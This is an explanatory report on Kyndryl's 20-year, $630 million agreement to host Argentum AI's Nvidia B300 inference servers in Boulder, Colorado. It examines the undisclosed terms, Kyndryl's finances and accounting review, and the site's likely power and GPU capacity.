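# Kyndryl's $630 million data center agreement with Argentum AI

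## The agreement as announced, and how AI hosting works

Kyndryl and Argentum have a 20-year, $630 million agreement to house artificial intelligence (AI) computers in a data center in Boulder, Colorado. Kyndryl, an IT services company that IBM spun off in 2021, provides the building and runs it. Argentum AI, a startup that rents out AI chips, installs its own machines there and sells time on them to other companies. Argentum announced the deal on November 17, 2026.

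The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computing for modern AI models. Argentum is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing power. General cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft sell many other kinds of computing as well. A neocloud can build its own data center or rent space in someone else's, and Argentum has taken space in Kyndryl's data center in Boulder.

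### The announced terms

Sugue (2026) reported the terms in *Argentum AI signs USD $630 million Kyndryl data deal*, on the trade site DataCenterNews. The agreement runs for 20 years and covers an initial 10 megawatts of capacity. Kyndryl provides the space and the data center operations. Argentum is deploying Nvidia B300 servers, each with eight GPUs, to run AI models for its customers. The companies described the facility as Tier III, a grade of reliability, and said deployment was already under way. They also said they intend to expand their work together as Argentum grows.

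The industry measures data centers in megawatts because electricity, more than floor space, usually limits how many GPUs a building can hold. The first phase in Boulder, at 10 megawatts, is small for a neocloud. *Argentum AI picks Rafay for GPU software orchestration* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the sites Argentum uses range from 10 megawatts to more than 100. Lambda, another neocloud, planned to open a Kansas City site with 24 megawatts and more than 10,000 GPUs of the B300's generation, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Lambda to establish AI factory facility in Kansas City*. Argentum has not said how many GPUs the Boulder site will have.

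Lambda was to be the sole tenant in Kansas City. Argentum called itself the "flagship anchor tenant" in Boulder, meaning the tenant whose commitment accounts for much of a building's use and income. The term allows for other tenants, and Kyndryl may have its own customers in the same halls. How much of the building Argentum will take is unknown.

The phrase "deployment already under way" is also vague. It could mean that a hall full of servers is running or that the first racks have been delivered. Neither company gave a date for full operation or said how much capacity is already in service.

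### Who announced it, and where Boulder comes from

Argentum AI (2026) issued the announcement through PR Newswire, titled *Argentum AI Signs $630M Data Center Collaboration With Kyndryl to Deploy NVIDIA GPUs*, with a San Francisco and New York dateline. The opening presents the news as coming from both companies, but the release lists only Argentum as its author.

Kyndryl appears to have published no release of its own, although eight days earlier it had used the same service to announce an expanded partnership with the software company ServiceNow (Kyndryl, 2026). Given its revenue, Kyndryl may regard $630 million over 20 years as too small for a release, and the smaller partner in a deal often makes the announcement. The president of Kyndryl's US business supplied a statement, so the company's involvement is not in doubt. But the figures were announced by Argentum, which has more to gain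 from publicity, and that is a reason to look for them in Kyndryl's filings.

The location is less well supported than the other terms. Sugue's article does not name a city. Boulder comes from *Kyndryl inks $630M pact with Argentum for Boulder data center* (Heltzell, 2026), which appeared in BizWest, a regional business paper, on the day of the release. There is no obvious reason to doubt it. Baxtel's *Kyndryl*, a page in a commercial data center directory, lists a Kyndryl site in Boulder at 6300 Diagonal Highway. It is reasonable to infer that the Argentum systems are going into that building, though neither company has given an address.

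### Training and inference

Argentum intends to use the Boulder systems for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. During training, computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the gap. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months before it finishes. Inference doesn't change the numbers. The model computes a reply to each request, which a chatbot does one word or fragment of a word at a time. This work continues for as long as people use the model.

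This difference affects the choice of building. GPUs in a big training run must communicate constantly, so developers want them packed into one large site. Inference requests are mostly independent of each other, so an operator can spread them over many servers or several cities. Ten megawatts would be far too little to train a leading model today, but it is workable for serving one. Interruptions are also more disruptive for inference. Engineers can restart a training run from its last saved state, whereas an outage at an inference site cuts off users immediately unless other sites can take over.

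Inference on the same hardware is an established business. In August 2026 IBM (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to sell computing to Together AI, an AI company, through a large inference cluster of Nvidia HGX B300 systems on IBM's cloud. By contrast, Kyndryl, IBM's former subsidiary, supplies the building in Boulder, while Argentum owns the chips and has to find customers to rent them.

The inference label describes how Argentum expects customers to use the B300 systems, which can also train models. According to Sugue, Argentum rents out dedicated bare-metal capacity, meaning whole physical servers that go to one customer without a shared software layer. Customers therefore largely decide what to run, and some may well adapt or train smaller models.

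### Who pays whom

Three kinds of business stand between a person using an AI application and the electricity company, and each pays the next.

The AI company is at the top and collects subscriptions or usage fees from its own users. Argentum targets customers of this kind, namely model builders, inference providers, and enterprises running AI for their own purposes.

The AI company pays the neocloud for computing, usually by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. A customer that takes one B300 server, which has eight GPUs, for a 30-day month uses 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $17,280. Customers can rent servers by the hour or commit to months or years, generally at a lower rate. They get working machines with software to manage them. Argentum chose Rafay Systems in April 2026 to supply software that sets up and manages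 a separate environment for each customer, Salivio reported.

The neocloud then has two large bills, one for chips and one for hosting. It usually buys the chips with borrowed money, often through GPU-backed loans, which are secured on the chips and on the customer contracts that use them. Sriram (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Neocloud firm Argentum AI in talks for $5 billion AI chip financing* that Argentum, which the server maker Super Micro backs, was in talks in October for $5 billion of chip financing. The hosting bill covers the room, electrical supply, cooling and physical security, and is due whether or not anyone is renting the GPUs.

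The data center operator, at the bottom of the chain, uses the hosting fees to pay for electricity, site staff, upkeep of generators and chillers, and rent or debt on the building, and keeps what is left as its margin.

This kind of hosting is called colocation. The operator rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant supplies the equipment. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, contrasts colocation companies, which lease to tenants, with hyperscalers, the major cloud platforms that run vast facilities mainly for their own workloads. Neoclouds are a growing class of tenant. The distinction matters to lenders and investors because the value of a colocation site depends on its tenants' ability to pay.

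Kyndryl is better known for managing other companies' computer systems, but it already sells colocation. A flyer for its data center in Research Triangle Park, North Carolina, lists "Colocation & Hosting" first among the site's services. It gives the site's designed IT load as 3,880 kilowatts, with 1,291 kilowatts, about a third, available. IT load is the power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other building needs. The Boulder agreement expands this existing business on a larger scale. Argentum's initial 10 megawatts is more than two and a half times the designed load of the whole North Carolina site.

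Kyndryl will operate the building in Boulder, and Argentum will operate the GPU clusters inside it. Argentum will also find customers and financing for the clusters.

These roles imply that Argentum pays Kyndryl the $630 million, although Sugue's account never states this outright. Argentum calls itself a tenant and finances its own clusters, and Kyndryl supplies what a hosting customer ordinarily buys, so Kyndryl has no evident reason to pay Argentum. A less likely possibility is a revenue share, in which Kyndryl would accept a portion of Argentum's rental income in place of some or all of a fixed fee. The release's title calls the deal a "collaboration", which would fit either structure. Under a revenue share, the $630 million would be a forecast, and Kyndryl would bear part of the risk that GPU rental prices fall. Under an ordinary hosting contract, Argentum bears that risk for as long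 as it can pay Kyndryl.

### What Tier III means

The Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization, introduced the four Tier grades in the mid-1990s. Each grade includes the requirements of those below it. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* defines the grades by what happens to the computers when something in the building stops working.

| Grade | Name | Planned maintenance | Unplanned failure |
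|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I | Basic capacity | Requires a site-wide shutdown | Affects the site |
| Tier II | Redundant capacity components | Still requires a site-wide shutdown | May affect the site if equipment fails; will affect it if a distribution path fails |
| Tier III | Concurrently maintainable | No interruption | Site remains exposed to equipment failure and operator error |
| Tier IV | Fault tolerant | No interruption | A single failure does not interrupt operations |

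Staff in a Tier III building can take any one chiller, generator or power line out of service for planned work while the computers keep running, because the building has spare equipment and a second path for power and cooling. An unexpected breakdown can still cause an outage.

Most data centers follow the Tier III standard, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. In the article, Matt Stansberry of the Uptime Institute gives staff safety as one reason, since a second path means nobody has to work on live electrical equipment. The Boulder site's Tier III grade therefore makes it suitable for commercial inference, but the grade is ordinary for the industry.

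The grade also guarantees less than people sometimes assume. Uptime Institute (2021) says it stopped attaching an expected number of hours of downtime to each Tier in 2009 because the way people run a site can matter as much as its design. It estimated that human error accounted for more than 70 percent of all downtime. If that is right, Kyndryl's skill as an operator should matter more in Boulder than the second power path.

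Only the Uptime Institute can certify a data center against its Tiers, but an owner can build to the standard, or say it has, without seeking a certificate. The institute certifies in stages, first the design documents and then the finished building, where its consultants watch tests on site. The second stage exists because builders depart from plans. The institute found that construction crews built more than 85 percent of designs incorrectly.

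The companies described the facility as Tier III without mentioning certification, and Kyndryl has its own grading scheme. The North Carolina flyer rates that site "Kyndryl Design Level 3 (Comparable to Uptime Tier 3)". The Boulder description may well be based on the same scale. An in-house rating can be accurate, but a customer who relies on it is trusting Kyndryl's judgment of its own building.

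### What each side said it gains

Andrew Sobko, Argentum's founder and chief executive, called the partnership "an important milestone for Argentum AI" and described Kyndryl as an "established" provider. Sugue reported the company's claim that the agreement gives it a building with enough power density for current GPU systems, meaning enough electricity for each rack of servers, which should let customers get inference capacity sooner. Such sites are scarce, and a neocloud earns nothing from its chips until it has somewhere to run them. A signed 20-year site probably also helps in talks with lenders, who will want to know where the chips securing their loans will run.

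Jamie Rutledge, president of Kyndryl's US business, spoke of "a unique opportunity to put Kyndryl capacity to work in an innovative way". The wording suggests that Kyndryl already had the capacity and was not using it fully, which would match the unsold third of the North Carolina site. Empty data center space costs money to maintain, so a tenant who fills it can improve an operator's finances even at a modest rent. How generous the rent is here depends heavily on what Kyndryl must first spend to make the space fit for B300 systems.

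Rutledge added that the arrangement would support Argentum "as it creates capacity for its customers". This wording describes the customers as Argentum's, so they will deal with Argentum rather than Kyndryl. If they leave, the vacancy will affect Argentum before it affects Kyndryl.

### What the companies have not disclosed

The companies gave no financial terms beyond the headline figure. More is known about some other neocloud deals. *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*, published by the landlord's law firm, Davis Polk, describes Nscale's lease of a 234-megawatt campus in Texas as a 10-year triple net lease. Under this standard form of lease, the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The companies have given no comparable description of the Boulder agreement, which could be a service contract rather than a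 lease. The following terms are undisclosed, and several of them could change the value of the deal by tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

- Argentum named no customers for the site. It said that its technology supports widely used AI applications, without identifying any. The omission stands out because Argentum's stated method is to sign long-term customers first and then finance and build what they need, as SiliconANGLE (2026) described it. Either the customers exist and want privacy, which is common, or Argentum has committed to this site ahead of demand.

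- There is no payment schedule. The $630 million is presumably total contract value, which adds up all the payments expected over a contract's life without discounting the later ones. Equal payments would come to $31.5 million a year. Many long leases instead start lower and rise annually. With a 3 percent annual increase, an assumed figure, the same total would mean about $23.4 million in the first year and $41.1 million in the last. Much more of the money would then depend on Argentum's health in the 2040s.

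- Neither side said who pays for electricity. Ten megawatts in constant use comes to 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent on the price of a kilowatt-hour adds $876,000 annually, or $17.5 million over the term. At an assumed 8 cents, power for 20 years would cost about $140 million. If the $630 million includes electricity, more than a fifth of it would go straight to the utility at that price, and Kyndryl would be exposed to rate increases. If Argentum pays for power separately, its total cost of hosting is well above the headline figure.

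- The 10 megawatts could refer to IT load or to the whole building's supply. The ratio between the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE: total power divided by IT load. At a PUE of 1.3, which is again only an example, a 10-megawatt supply leaves about 7.7 megawatts for computers, while a 10-megawatt IT load requires a supply of 13.

- Somebody has to pay for any refitting. GPU servers draw far more power per rack than the office and banking systems that older data centers housed, and they may need new electrical gear and cooling. Cleary Gottlieb puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30 to 50 percent of a data center's total capital cost. Kyndryl might fund the work and recover it through the rent, or Argentum might pay up front and get a lower rent.

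- The companies mentioned no guarantees. A landlord taking a young company as a tenant for 20 years would normally want a deposit, a bank's letter of credit, or a promise from a stronger company to pay if the tenant cannot. Suppose Argentum made equal payments and failed after five years. Kyndryl would have received $157.5 million, and the other $472.5 million would depend on whatever security it had obtained and on finding a new tenant.

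- Termination rights are unknown as well. If Argentum could leave after ten years without penalty, the firm commitment would be $315 million on equal payments, and the companies could still announce the deal as 20 years and $630 million. Kyndryl might have exit rights too, for instance if Argentum fell behind on its rent.

- The planned expansion has no size, price or date. "Initial" implies that more capacity could follow, but an intention to expand binds nobody. Argentum might hold an option on further space in Boulder, with Kyndryl obliged to keep it free. Or the two might have agreed only to talk again.

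## What Kyndryl's accounts and filings show

Kyndryl has data centers because its customers used to want their IT supplier to house their machines as well as run them. The company was IBM's infrastructure services unit until November 2021, when IBM spun it off with data centers and offices. Customers such as banks and airlines that outsourced their computing to IBM had handed over their mainframes and servers, which IBM often kept in its own data centers.

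### Why there is room to spare

Kyndryl's customers now need less of this space. Many are moving systems to public clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, and Kyndryl earns money by helping them move. International Business Times' *Kyndryl Stock Rockets as Earnings Beat, Strong Signings and Reaffirmed Outlook* (2026) put its revenue from work connected with the big cloud companies at more than $550 million in the quarter to September 2026, up 27 percent from a year earlier. Some of these moves must leave empty racks in Kyndryl's own buildings.

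Kyndryl has also been letting low-margin contracts inherited from IBM expire. Its US revenue fell from $4.3 billion in the year to March 2024 to $3.8 billion in the year to March 2026, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Kyndryl took charges of $39 million in fiscal 2024 and $48 million in fiscal 2025 for leased and owned assets that it had stopped using. (Its fiscal years end in March of the year named.) It concluded that it neither intended nor was practically able to sublet or sell some leased properties inherited from IBM. The charges show that Kyndryl had surplus property, but not how much of it was data centers, because the company did not separate data centers from offices.

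At the end of March 2026, Kyndryl owned or leased about 9.0 million square feet worldwide, including 3.6 million in the United States. It did not disclose the number of sites or the split between owned and leased space. About a tenth of its 72,000 employees work in the United States, so it has roughly 500 square feet of property per employee there, compared with about 83 elsewhere. Offices alone would not explain that gap, so a large part of the American space probably holds or once held computers.

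Whether Kyndryl owns the building matters more for this deal than for most of its contracts. Its real estate leases last about five years on average. Kyndryl needs no landlord's consent to promise a tenant 20 years in a building it owns. In a leased building, it would need a lease or renewal options of the same length, and would risk its own rent rising faster than Argentum's payments.

### The deal beside Kyndryl's results

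Kyndryl is a large company with thin profits and flat revenue. The September figures come from International Business Times and from *Kyndryl CEO* (Kovar, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN about the latest earnings call.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.06 billion | $15.09 billion | $3.65 billion |
| Income before tax | $435 million | $414 million | $112 million |
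| Net income | $252 million | $198 million | $59 million |
| New contracts signed | $18.2 billion | $13.5 billion | $4.1 billion |

The Argentum agreement averages $31.5 million a year, or 0.2 percent of Kyndryl's revenue in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 totaled about $14.9 billion, which gives the same share. The agreement would be less than 1 percent of US revenue. Kyndryl's five largest customers supply about a tenth of its revenue, an average of roughly $300 million a year each, so Argentum would pay around a tenth as much as the average one.

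The effect on profit depends on costs that neither company has disclosed, but rough limits can be estimated. Kyndryl's cost of services was 78 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026. At that average, Argentum's payments of $31.5 million a year would leave about $6.9 million before overheads. If the space would otherwise stand empty, and Argentum paid for its own electricity and the refit, most of the $31.5 million might be extra profit. In August Kyndryl (2026) forecast adjusted pretax income of $600 million to $700 million for fiscal 2027, and it repeated the forecast in November. The deal would therefore add between 1 and 5 percent to the midpoint of that range, though 5 percent is a generous estimate.

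The agreement looks much bigger when measured by signings, Kyndryl's initial estimate of the value of a customer's commitment over the whole contract. At $630 million, it would equal 15 percent of all signings in the September quarter and nearly 5 percent of those in fiscal 2026. Kyndryl's largest signing since leaving IBM was $1.8 billion. The 20-year term inflates the agreement's value relative to Kyndryl's other contracts, which last a little over five years on average. A five-year contract at the same annual rate would count as $157.5 million.

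Kyndryl's signings fell 26 percent in fiscal 2026, which the company blamed on slower customer decisions and changes in the amount of IBM content in its contracts. Signings then grew 34 percent in the first half of fiscal 2027. Kyndryl has some reason to want a large contract on its books, although nobody has shown that this influenced the Argentum deal.

Kyndryl can probably afford a modest refit. In fiscal 2026 its operations generated $948 million of cash and it spent $608 million on equipment and buildings, leaving $340 million. At the end of March it had $2.6 billion of cash and $3.9 billion of debt, excluding finance leases, and could borrow another $2.2 billion from its banks. But $700 million of its notes came due in October 2026, and the company had said it intended to refinance them, subject to market conditions. Its longest-dated notes mature in 2041, about five years before a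 20-year agreement signed in 2026 would end.

### The accounting review

Kyndryl agreed to the Argentum deal during an unusually bad year. On February 9, 2026, it disclosed that the SEC's enforcement division had asked it for documents. Fortune (2026) reported that Kyndryl's audit committee was reviewing how the company managed cash, how it presented adjusted free cash flow to investors, and whether its financial controls worked. David Wyshner, the chief financial officer, and Edward Sebold, the general counsel, left immediately. Kyndryl also delayed its quarterly report.

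The main issue was that Kyndryl had been deferring some payments to suppliers from one quarter to the next, sometimes past the suppliers' due dates. A company that pays a bill in April instead of March has more cash at the end of March, without having earned any more. This can be a legitimate way to manage cash, but investors need to know about it to judge how much cash the business produces.

On the same day, Kyndryl lowered its forecast of free cash flow for fiscal 2026 from $550 million to between $325 million and $375 million, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm seeking clients for a shareholder class action. The firm has an interest in portraying Kyndryl badly, but the forecast is a matter of record.

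Eight days later Kyndryl filed the late report and amended earlier ones. The trade site CFO Dive reported that the company acknowledged material weaknesses, meaning control failures serious enough that a significant error could get into the accounts unnoticed. Kyndryl also amended its annual report for fiscal 2025 to explain its cash practices and add the finding of its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, that the company's financial controls had not been effective.

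In its *Form 10-K* from May, Kyndryl said the cause was that senior finance executives had not been transparent with the chief executive, the audit committee and the board. It also said it had failed to pass some hotline complaints to the audit committee. Management said these failures had caused no misstatement in the accounts and that it expected to fix them by March 2027. By May, Kyndryl was describing the SEC matter as an investigation and said it could not predict the outcome.

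The company has since hired permanent replacements, the former finance chief and former general counsel of the advertising group Interpublic. CFO Dive reported that the new finance chief would start on July 20, four months before the Argentum announcement.

The review concerned Kyndryl's payments to suppliers, its cash-flow reporting and its internal controls, and the company restated no revenue, so none of this gives a reason to doubt that the agreement exists. After a cash-flow scandal, a tenant that pays regularly for unused space is attractive to Kyndryl, but a refit that takes cash up front is less so. StockStory's *Kyndryl (NYSE:KD) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates* (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $459 million in the June quarter, compared with minus $252 million a year earlier. The June quarter is usually weak because annual software and incentive payments fall in it, but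 the larger outflow this year may partly reflect Kyndryl paying its suppliers sooner.

### The share price

Kyndryl's stock fell a record 55 percent in one day after the February news, according to Bloomberg's *Kyndryl Sinks as CFO Departs, Accounting Review Disclosed* (2026). The company paid an average of $25.13 a share to buy back its stock in January and $12.71 in March. The stock fell almost 11 percent more on May 6, when adjusted quarterly earnings came in at 18 cents a share, against the 45 cents analysts had expected (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

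On November 4, 13 days before the Argentum announcement, Kyndryl's shares rose more than 26 percent, from $12.94 to $16.34, because the company had beaten earnings forecasts and reported strong signings. The recovery took its market value to about $3.6 billion, still roughly half the level of a year earlier.

Nobody appears to have reported a share-price reaction to the deal. A small move would be hard to interpret because the stock moved by more than 5 percent on 23 days in the year to July, according to StockStory's *Why Kyndryl (KD) Stock Is Up Today* (2026). If the agreement brought in $6.9 million a year before overheads and tax, 20 years of that income would be worth about $67 million today at an assumed discount rate of 8 percent. That is a little under 2 percent of Kyndryl's market value in early November, and the stock often moves more than that on an ordinary day.

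The $630 million is gross income over two decades, before any costs, whereas Kyndryl's $3.6 billion market value reflects what shareholders expect to keep. The first figure is about a sixth of the second, but that ratio doesn't show how much of the company's value comes from the deal.

### What Kyndryl has told investors about the deal

No mention of Argentum has been found in Kyndryl's filings or earnings calls, largely because of timing. The latest annual report, which covers the year to March 2026, came out about six months before the deal was announced. The latest earnings call, on November 4, also took place before the announcement.

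Even so, Martin Schroeter, the chief executive, used that call to preview other news. Kovar reported that he told analysts to expect a product developed with ServiceNow the following week, along with an offering for customers worried about control of their data. Schroeter also discussed AI laboratories in Dallas and Luxembourg. Kovar does not mention hosting chips for AI companies. Management probably regards the Boulder agreement as a useful property deal and not as a new strategy, though Schroeter may have been waiting for Argentum to announce it.

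American companies must file a Form 8-K, normally within four business days, when they sign a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business. Kyndryl could reasonably decide that a contract worth 0.2 percent of revenue doesn't qualify, especially as it already sells colocation, so the lack of a separate filing would be weak evidence against the deal. But without a filing, investors have neither the contract nor a statement of its terms that Kyndryl is answerable for under the SEC's filing rules.

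The signing date is also unclear. Argentum was already deploying machines by November 17, so the parties may have signed weeks or months earlier. If they signed before the end of September, the $4.1 billion of signings for that quarter could include the agreement. Otherwise, it should count toward the December quarter. Kyndryl publishes signings as a total, so outsiders may not be able to identify the contract in either quarter's figure.

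The amount Kyndryl counts could also be lower than $630 million. Under its definition, the estimate reflects the agreement's length and any charges for ending it early, so it would be lower if Argentum could leave cheaply.

### A lease or a service

Kyndryl could account for the agreement in several ways, depending on what the contract gives Argentum. Kyndryl treats a contract as containing a lease if the customer gets the right to control a particular asset for a period in exchange for payment. A locked hall that only Argentum can use would probably meet that test, but a promise of 10 megawatts somewhere in the building probably would not if Kyndryl were free to move the servers.

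| Treatment | When Kyndryl records revenue | What investors could see |
|---|---|---|
| Operating lease | In equal amounts over the term | A large increase in future rentals owed by customers |
| Sales-type lease | Mostly at the start | A jump in revenue and a long-term sum owed by the tenant |
| Service contract | As Kyndryl provides the service | Slightly higher US revenue, with little to identify the source |

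An operating lease would be the easiest to spot. At the end of March 2026, customers were due to pay Kyndryl $167 million in future rent under operating leases they could not cancel, including $26 million in fiscal 2027. If all $630 million counted as fixed rent, that total would rise to nearly $800 million. A good place to look for the increase is the schedule of future rent in the next annual report, which should appear around May 2027.

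Revenue from an operating lease can also differ from the cash received. Suppose Argentum's payments start at $23.4 million and rise 3 percent a year, as in the earlier example. Kyndryl would record $31.5 million of revenue in the first year, about $8 million more than it received. Later in the term, it would receive more cash than it recorded as revenue. Kyndryl would need to explain the difference clearly because its cash reporting is already under scrutiny.

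A sales-type lease treats the arrangement more like a sale on credit. US accounting rules generally require it when, for example, the lease covers most of the asset's remaining useful life or the payments amount to nearly all of its value. Kyndryl would record the present value of the rent at the start and earn interest afterward. At an 8 percent discount rate, $31.5 million a year for 20 years has a present value of about $309 million. Recording even part of that in one quarter would make that quarter's revenue far higher than the cash received.

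Kyndryl began using sales-type lease accounting on a significant scale in fiscal 2026, when it recorded $175 million of revenue from such leases. Those contracts run for five or six years and end with a sale of the asset, so they seem more likely to cover computer equipment than halls in a building. A twenty-year term could cover most of the remaining life of an older data center, so Kyndryl could use the method in Boulder, but there is no sign that Argentum will end up owning anything there except its servers.

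Kyndryl will most likely account for the agreement as part lease and part service, since Argentum is getting both space and data center operations. Kyndryl's policy is to divide the price of such a contract according to what each part would sell for separately. The rental schedule would then include only some of the $630 million, and the rest would be reported as ordinary service revenue. A small increase in the schedule would therefore not prove that the $630 million figure was wrong.

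If Kyndryl pays for the refit's new power and cooling equipment, its capital spending rises and its free cash flow falls before it receives much rent. If Argentum pays in advance, Kyndryl receives cash early and records the revenue over time.

### Why Kyndryl would agree, and what it gives up

The strongest argument for Kyndryl to make the deal is that it already has the building and pays for its upkeep whether or not anyone rents the halls. Kyndryl has earned little from spare property so far. Its sublease income across the whole company was $17 million in fiscal 2026, and Argentum alone would pay nearly twice that each year.

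Argentum also appears to be Kyndryl's first publicly announced tenant of this type. Kyndryl's annual report lists six kinds of service, from cloud to network support, none of which is renting space to AI chip companies. A working site in Boulder would give Kyndryl an example to show other neoclouds, as well as its own customers who want private AI systems outside the public clouds. That experience might be worth more than the rent if Kyndryl has other suitable buildings, but it would be worth much less if Boulder is a rare site with spare power.

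However, Kyndryl may have to spend heavily before it earns much. If a refit cost $50 million, which is an assumed figure, it would take more than a year and a half of Argentum's payments to cover it, even before running costs. That sum would equal about 8 percent of Kyndryl's capital spending in fiscal 2026. The company has also said it wants to become a "flat, fast and focused services company", and long-term investment in a building for someone else's chips does not fit that aim well.

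The agreement would also reduce Kyndryl's flexibility by committing the space and, perhaps more importantly, the power until about 2046. Banks, insurers and other financial companies provide about 45 percent of its revenue, and some of them may later want AI systems in a building run by a supplier they know. Kyndryl might then have to turn them away from Boulder or build elsewhere. If data center rents rise, a fixed price would also leave Kyndryl earning less than the market rate for many years.

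The value of this flexibility depends on what Kyndryl would otherwise do with the halls. It gives up very little if they would have stayed empty for another decade, but if other tenants were waiting, 20 years is a long time to be tied to one, particularly a startup. Kyndryl rated all the customers on its existing sales-type leases as low risk, which typically means investment-grade credit. Argentum would probably not qualify without a guarantee from a stronger company, so the security Kyndryl obtained may matter as much as the rent.

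## What the Boulder building can hold

The cost of a refit depends on what the Boulder site already has. IBM opened its best-documented hall there in 2008, when data centers mostly held mainframes and ordinary business servers. The campus has more than enough floor space for 10 megawatts of B300 systems. Whether it has enough electrical and cooling equipment is much less certain, because IBM's announcements about the hall didn't state its capacity in megawatts.

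### From IBM campus to Kyndryl site

IBM bought 160 acres beside the road from Boulder to Longmont in 1957 and broke ground in 1965. By 2007 the campus had about 225,000 square feet of raised floor. This flooring, usual in older computer halls, has removable panels with room underneath for cold air and cables. IBM then decided to convert an office building into another computer hall. In an announcement carried by the press release site PresseBox, it linked the project partly to a five-year, $480 million agreement with a large US customer.

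The hall opened in June 2008. World of Print's *IBM Opens Its Greenest Data Center in North America* (2008), a copy of IBM's release, puts the building at 115,000 square feet, including 70,000 of raised floor. The builders kept 98 percent of the office building's shell. The addition gave the campus nearly 300,000 square feet of raised floor, making it IBM's largest data center in the world, as Miller's *IBM's Big Green Data Center in Boulder* (2008) also reported.

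Kyndryl took over the data center when the company split from IBM. It may now occupy about three-quarters of the campus, with IBM, Lexmark and Ricoh in the rest, according to *ZIP Code 80314 in Boulder, CO*, a page in a commercial postal directory. Such a directory is a weak source for who occupies a property, and no other source confirms the figure.

No source confirms that the Argentum systems are going to this campus at 6300 Diagonal Highway. The best evidence for it is that Kyndryl seems to have nowhere else in the area to put them. Baxtel lists no other Kyndryl data center within about 15 miles.

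Even if the address is right, it doesn't identify the hall. About three-quarters of the raised floor in 2008 was in older parts of the campus. The 2008 hall has better cooling, so it would be the natural choice for GPUs, but Kyndryl may have other customers in it.

### The directory's power figures

Baxtel's figures for the Boulder data center almost certainly describe a different building, so they don't establish whether this one can hold 10 megawatts. Baxtel lists a first phase of about 60,000 square feet and 6 megawatts, and a final design of about 100,000 square feet and 15 megawatts.

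IBM opened a data center in Research Triangle Park, North Carolina, in February 2010. Mission Critical's *Are Data Centers Beginning to Compete on Efficiency* gives that site the same two phases, floor areas and megawatts as the directory gives Boulder. An IBM vice president gave the same numbers for North Carolina in an interview for eWeek's *IBM Opens Cloud Ready Energy Efficient Data Center*. The directory's Boulder entry shares other details with the North Carolina description, including a reflective roof, rainwater collection and a cooling design 50 percent more efficient than a conventional one, whereas IBM's figure for Boulder was 40 percent. The entry also contradicts itself, because a data center with 70,000 square feet of floor cannot reach a final design of 100,000 without an extension.

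The North Carolina site is still a useful guide to what IBM was building at the time. Its first phase works out to 100 watts per square foot and its final design to 150. At those densities, Boulder's 70,000 square feet would have a capacity of 7 or 10.5 megawatts.

These estimates may be too generous. Kyndryl's flyer for the North Carolina site lists a designed IT load of 3.88 megawatts, below the 6 megawatts IBM gave for the first phase. IBM may have been counting the whole building's power, or Kyndryl may have only part of the hall. If the 3.88 megawatts is for the original 60,000 square feet, the computers have about 65 watts per square foot. At that density, a hall of Boulder's size would support about 4.5 megawatts of IT load. If the announced 10 megawatts is also IT load, that is less than half of what Argentum has contracted for.

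The campus probably has more power capacity than the 2008 hall alone. At 65 watts per square foot, its 295,000 square feet of raised floor would have supported about 19 megawatts in 2008. Much of the older equipment may be gone, which would leave spare capacity in the electricity connection. Kyndryl may also have upgraded the 2008 hall, whose capacity IBM described as expandable. Ten megawatts is therefore plausible for the campus, but it may be more than the 2008 hall could support as IBM built it.

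### How many GPUs fit in 10 megawatts

An eight-GPU B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, though the exact draw depends on the manufacturer and configuration. A cluster also needs network switches, storage and a few ordinary servers to manage the rest. Allowing 15 percent more for these brings the total to 16.1 kilowatts per server, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU.

If the 10 megawatts is IT load, it can run 621 servers at 16.1 kilowatts each, with 4,968 GPUs in total. If it is the supply to the whole building, a PUE of 1.3 leaves 7.7 megawatts for computers, enough for 477 servers with 3,816 GPUs.

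Other projects give a rough check. ServerNews' *Австралийская SharonAI Holdings купит 40 тыс. ускорителей GB300* (2026), an article on a Russian trade site, reports that the Australian neocloud SharonAI agreed to deploy up to 40,000 GB300s in a 72-megawatt project. The GB300 is from the same generation as the B300, but Nvidia combines it with its own processors in a large liquid-cooled rack. SharonAI also expected to have more than 55,000 Nvidia GPUs and 132 megawatts across its sites by the middle of 2027. Lambda's planned 24-megawatt site in Kansas City would hold more than 10,000 GPUs.

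| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per GPU | GPUs in 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| B300 servers, 10 megawatts of IT load | 2.0 | About 5,000 |
| B300 servers, 10 megawatts for the whole building | 2.6 | About 3,800 |
| SharonAI's 72-megawatt project | 1.8 | About 5,600 |
| SharonAI's planned total | 2.4 | About 4,200 |
| Lambda in Kansas City | 2.4 | About 4,200 |

The other projects give figures on either side of the 5,000 estimate, although none is an exact match. SharonAI's 40,000 GPUs is a maximum, so the real power per GPU could be higher than 1.8 kilowatts. Its 132 megawatts may include space that will still be empty in 2027, which would make the 2.4-kilowatt figure too high. Neither company clearly states whether its megawatts include cooling.

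The more likely number for Boulder is 5,000 GPUs if Argentum fills the space, because colocation companies generally sell IT load and Kyndryl's flyer for North Carolina uses that measure. The same IT load would run about 5,800 GPUs if each server drew 12 kilowatts, or about 4,300 if each drew 16.

Argentum could also fit in more GPUs by limiting the power each one draws. During inference, part of a GPU's computing capacity often sits idle while it waits for data from memory, so a modest limit may reduce speed only slightly. But customers who rent a whole server will generally expect its full performance, and they would get a slower machine than they expected if a neocloud limited its power without telling them.

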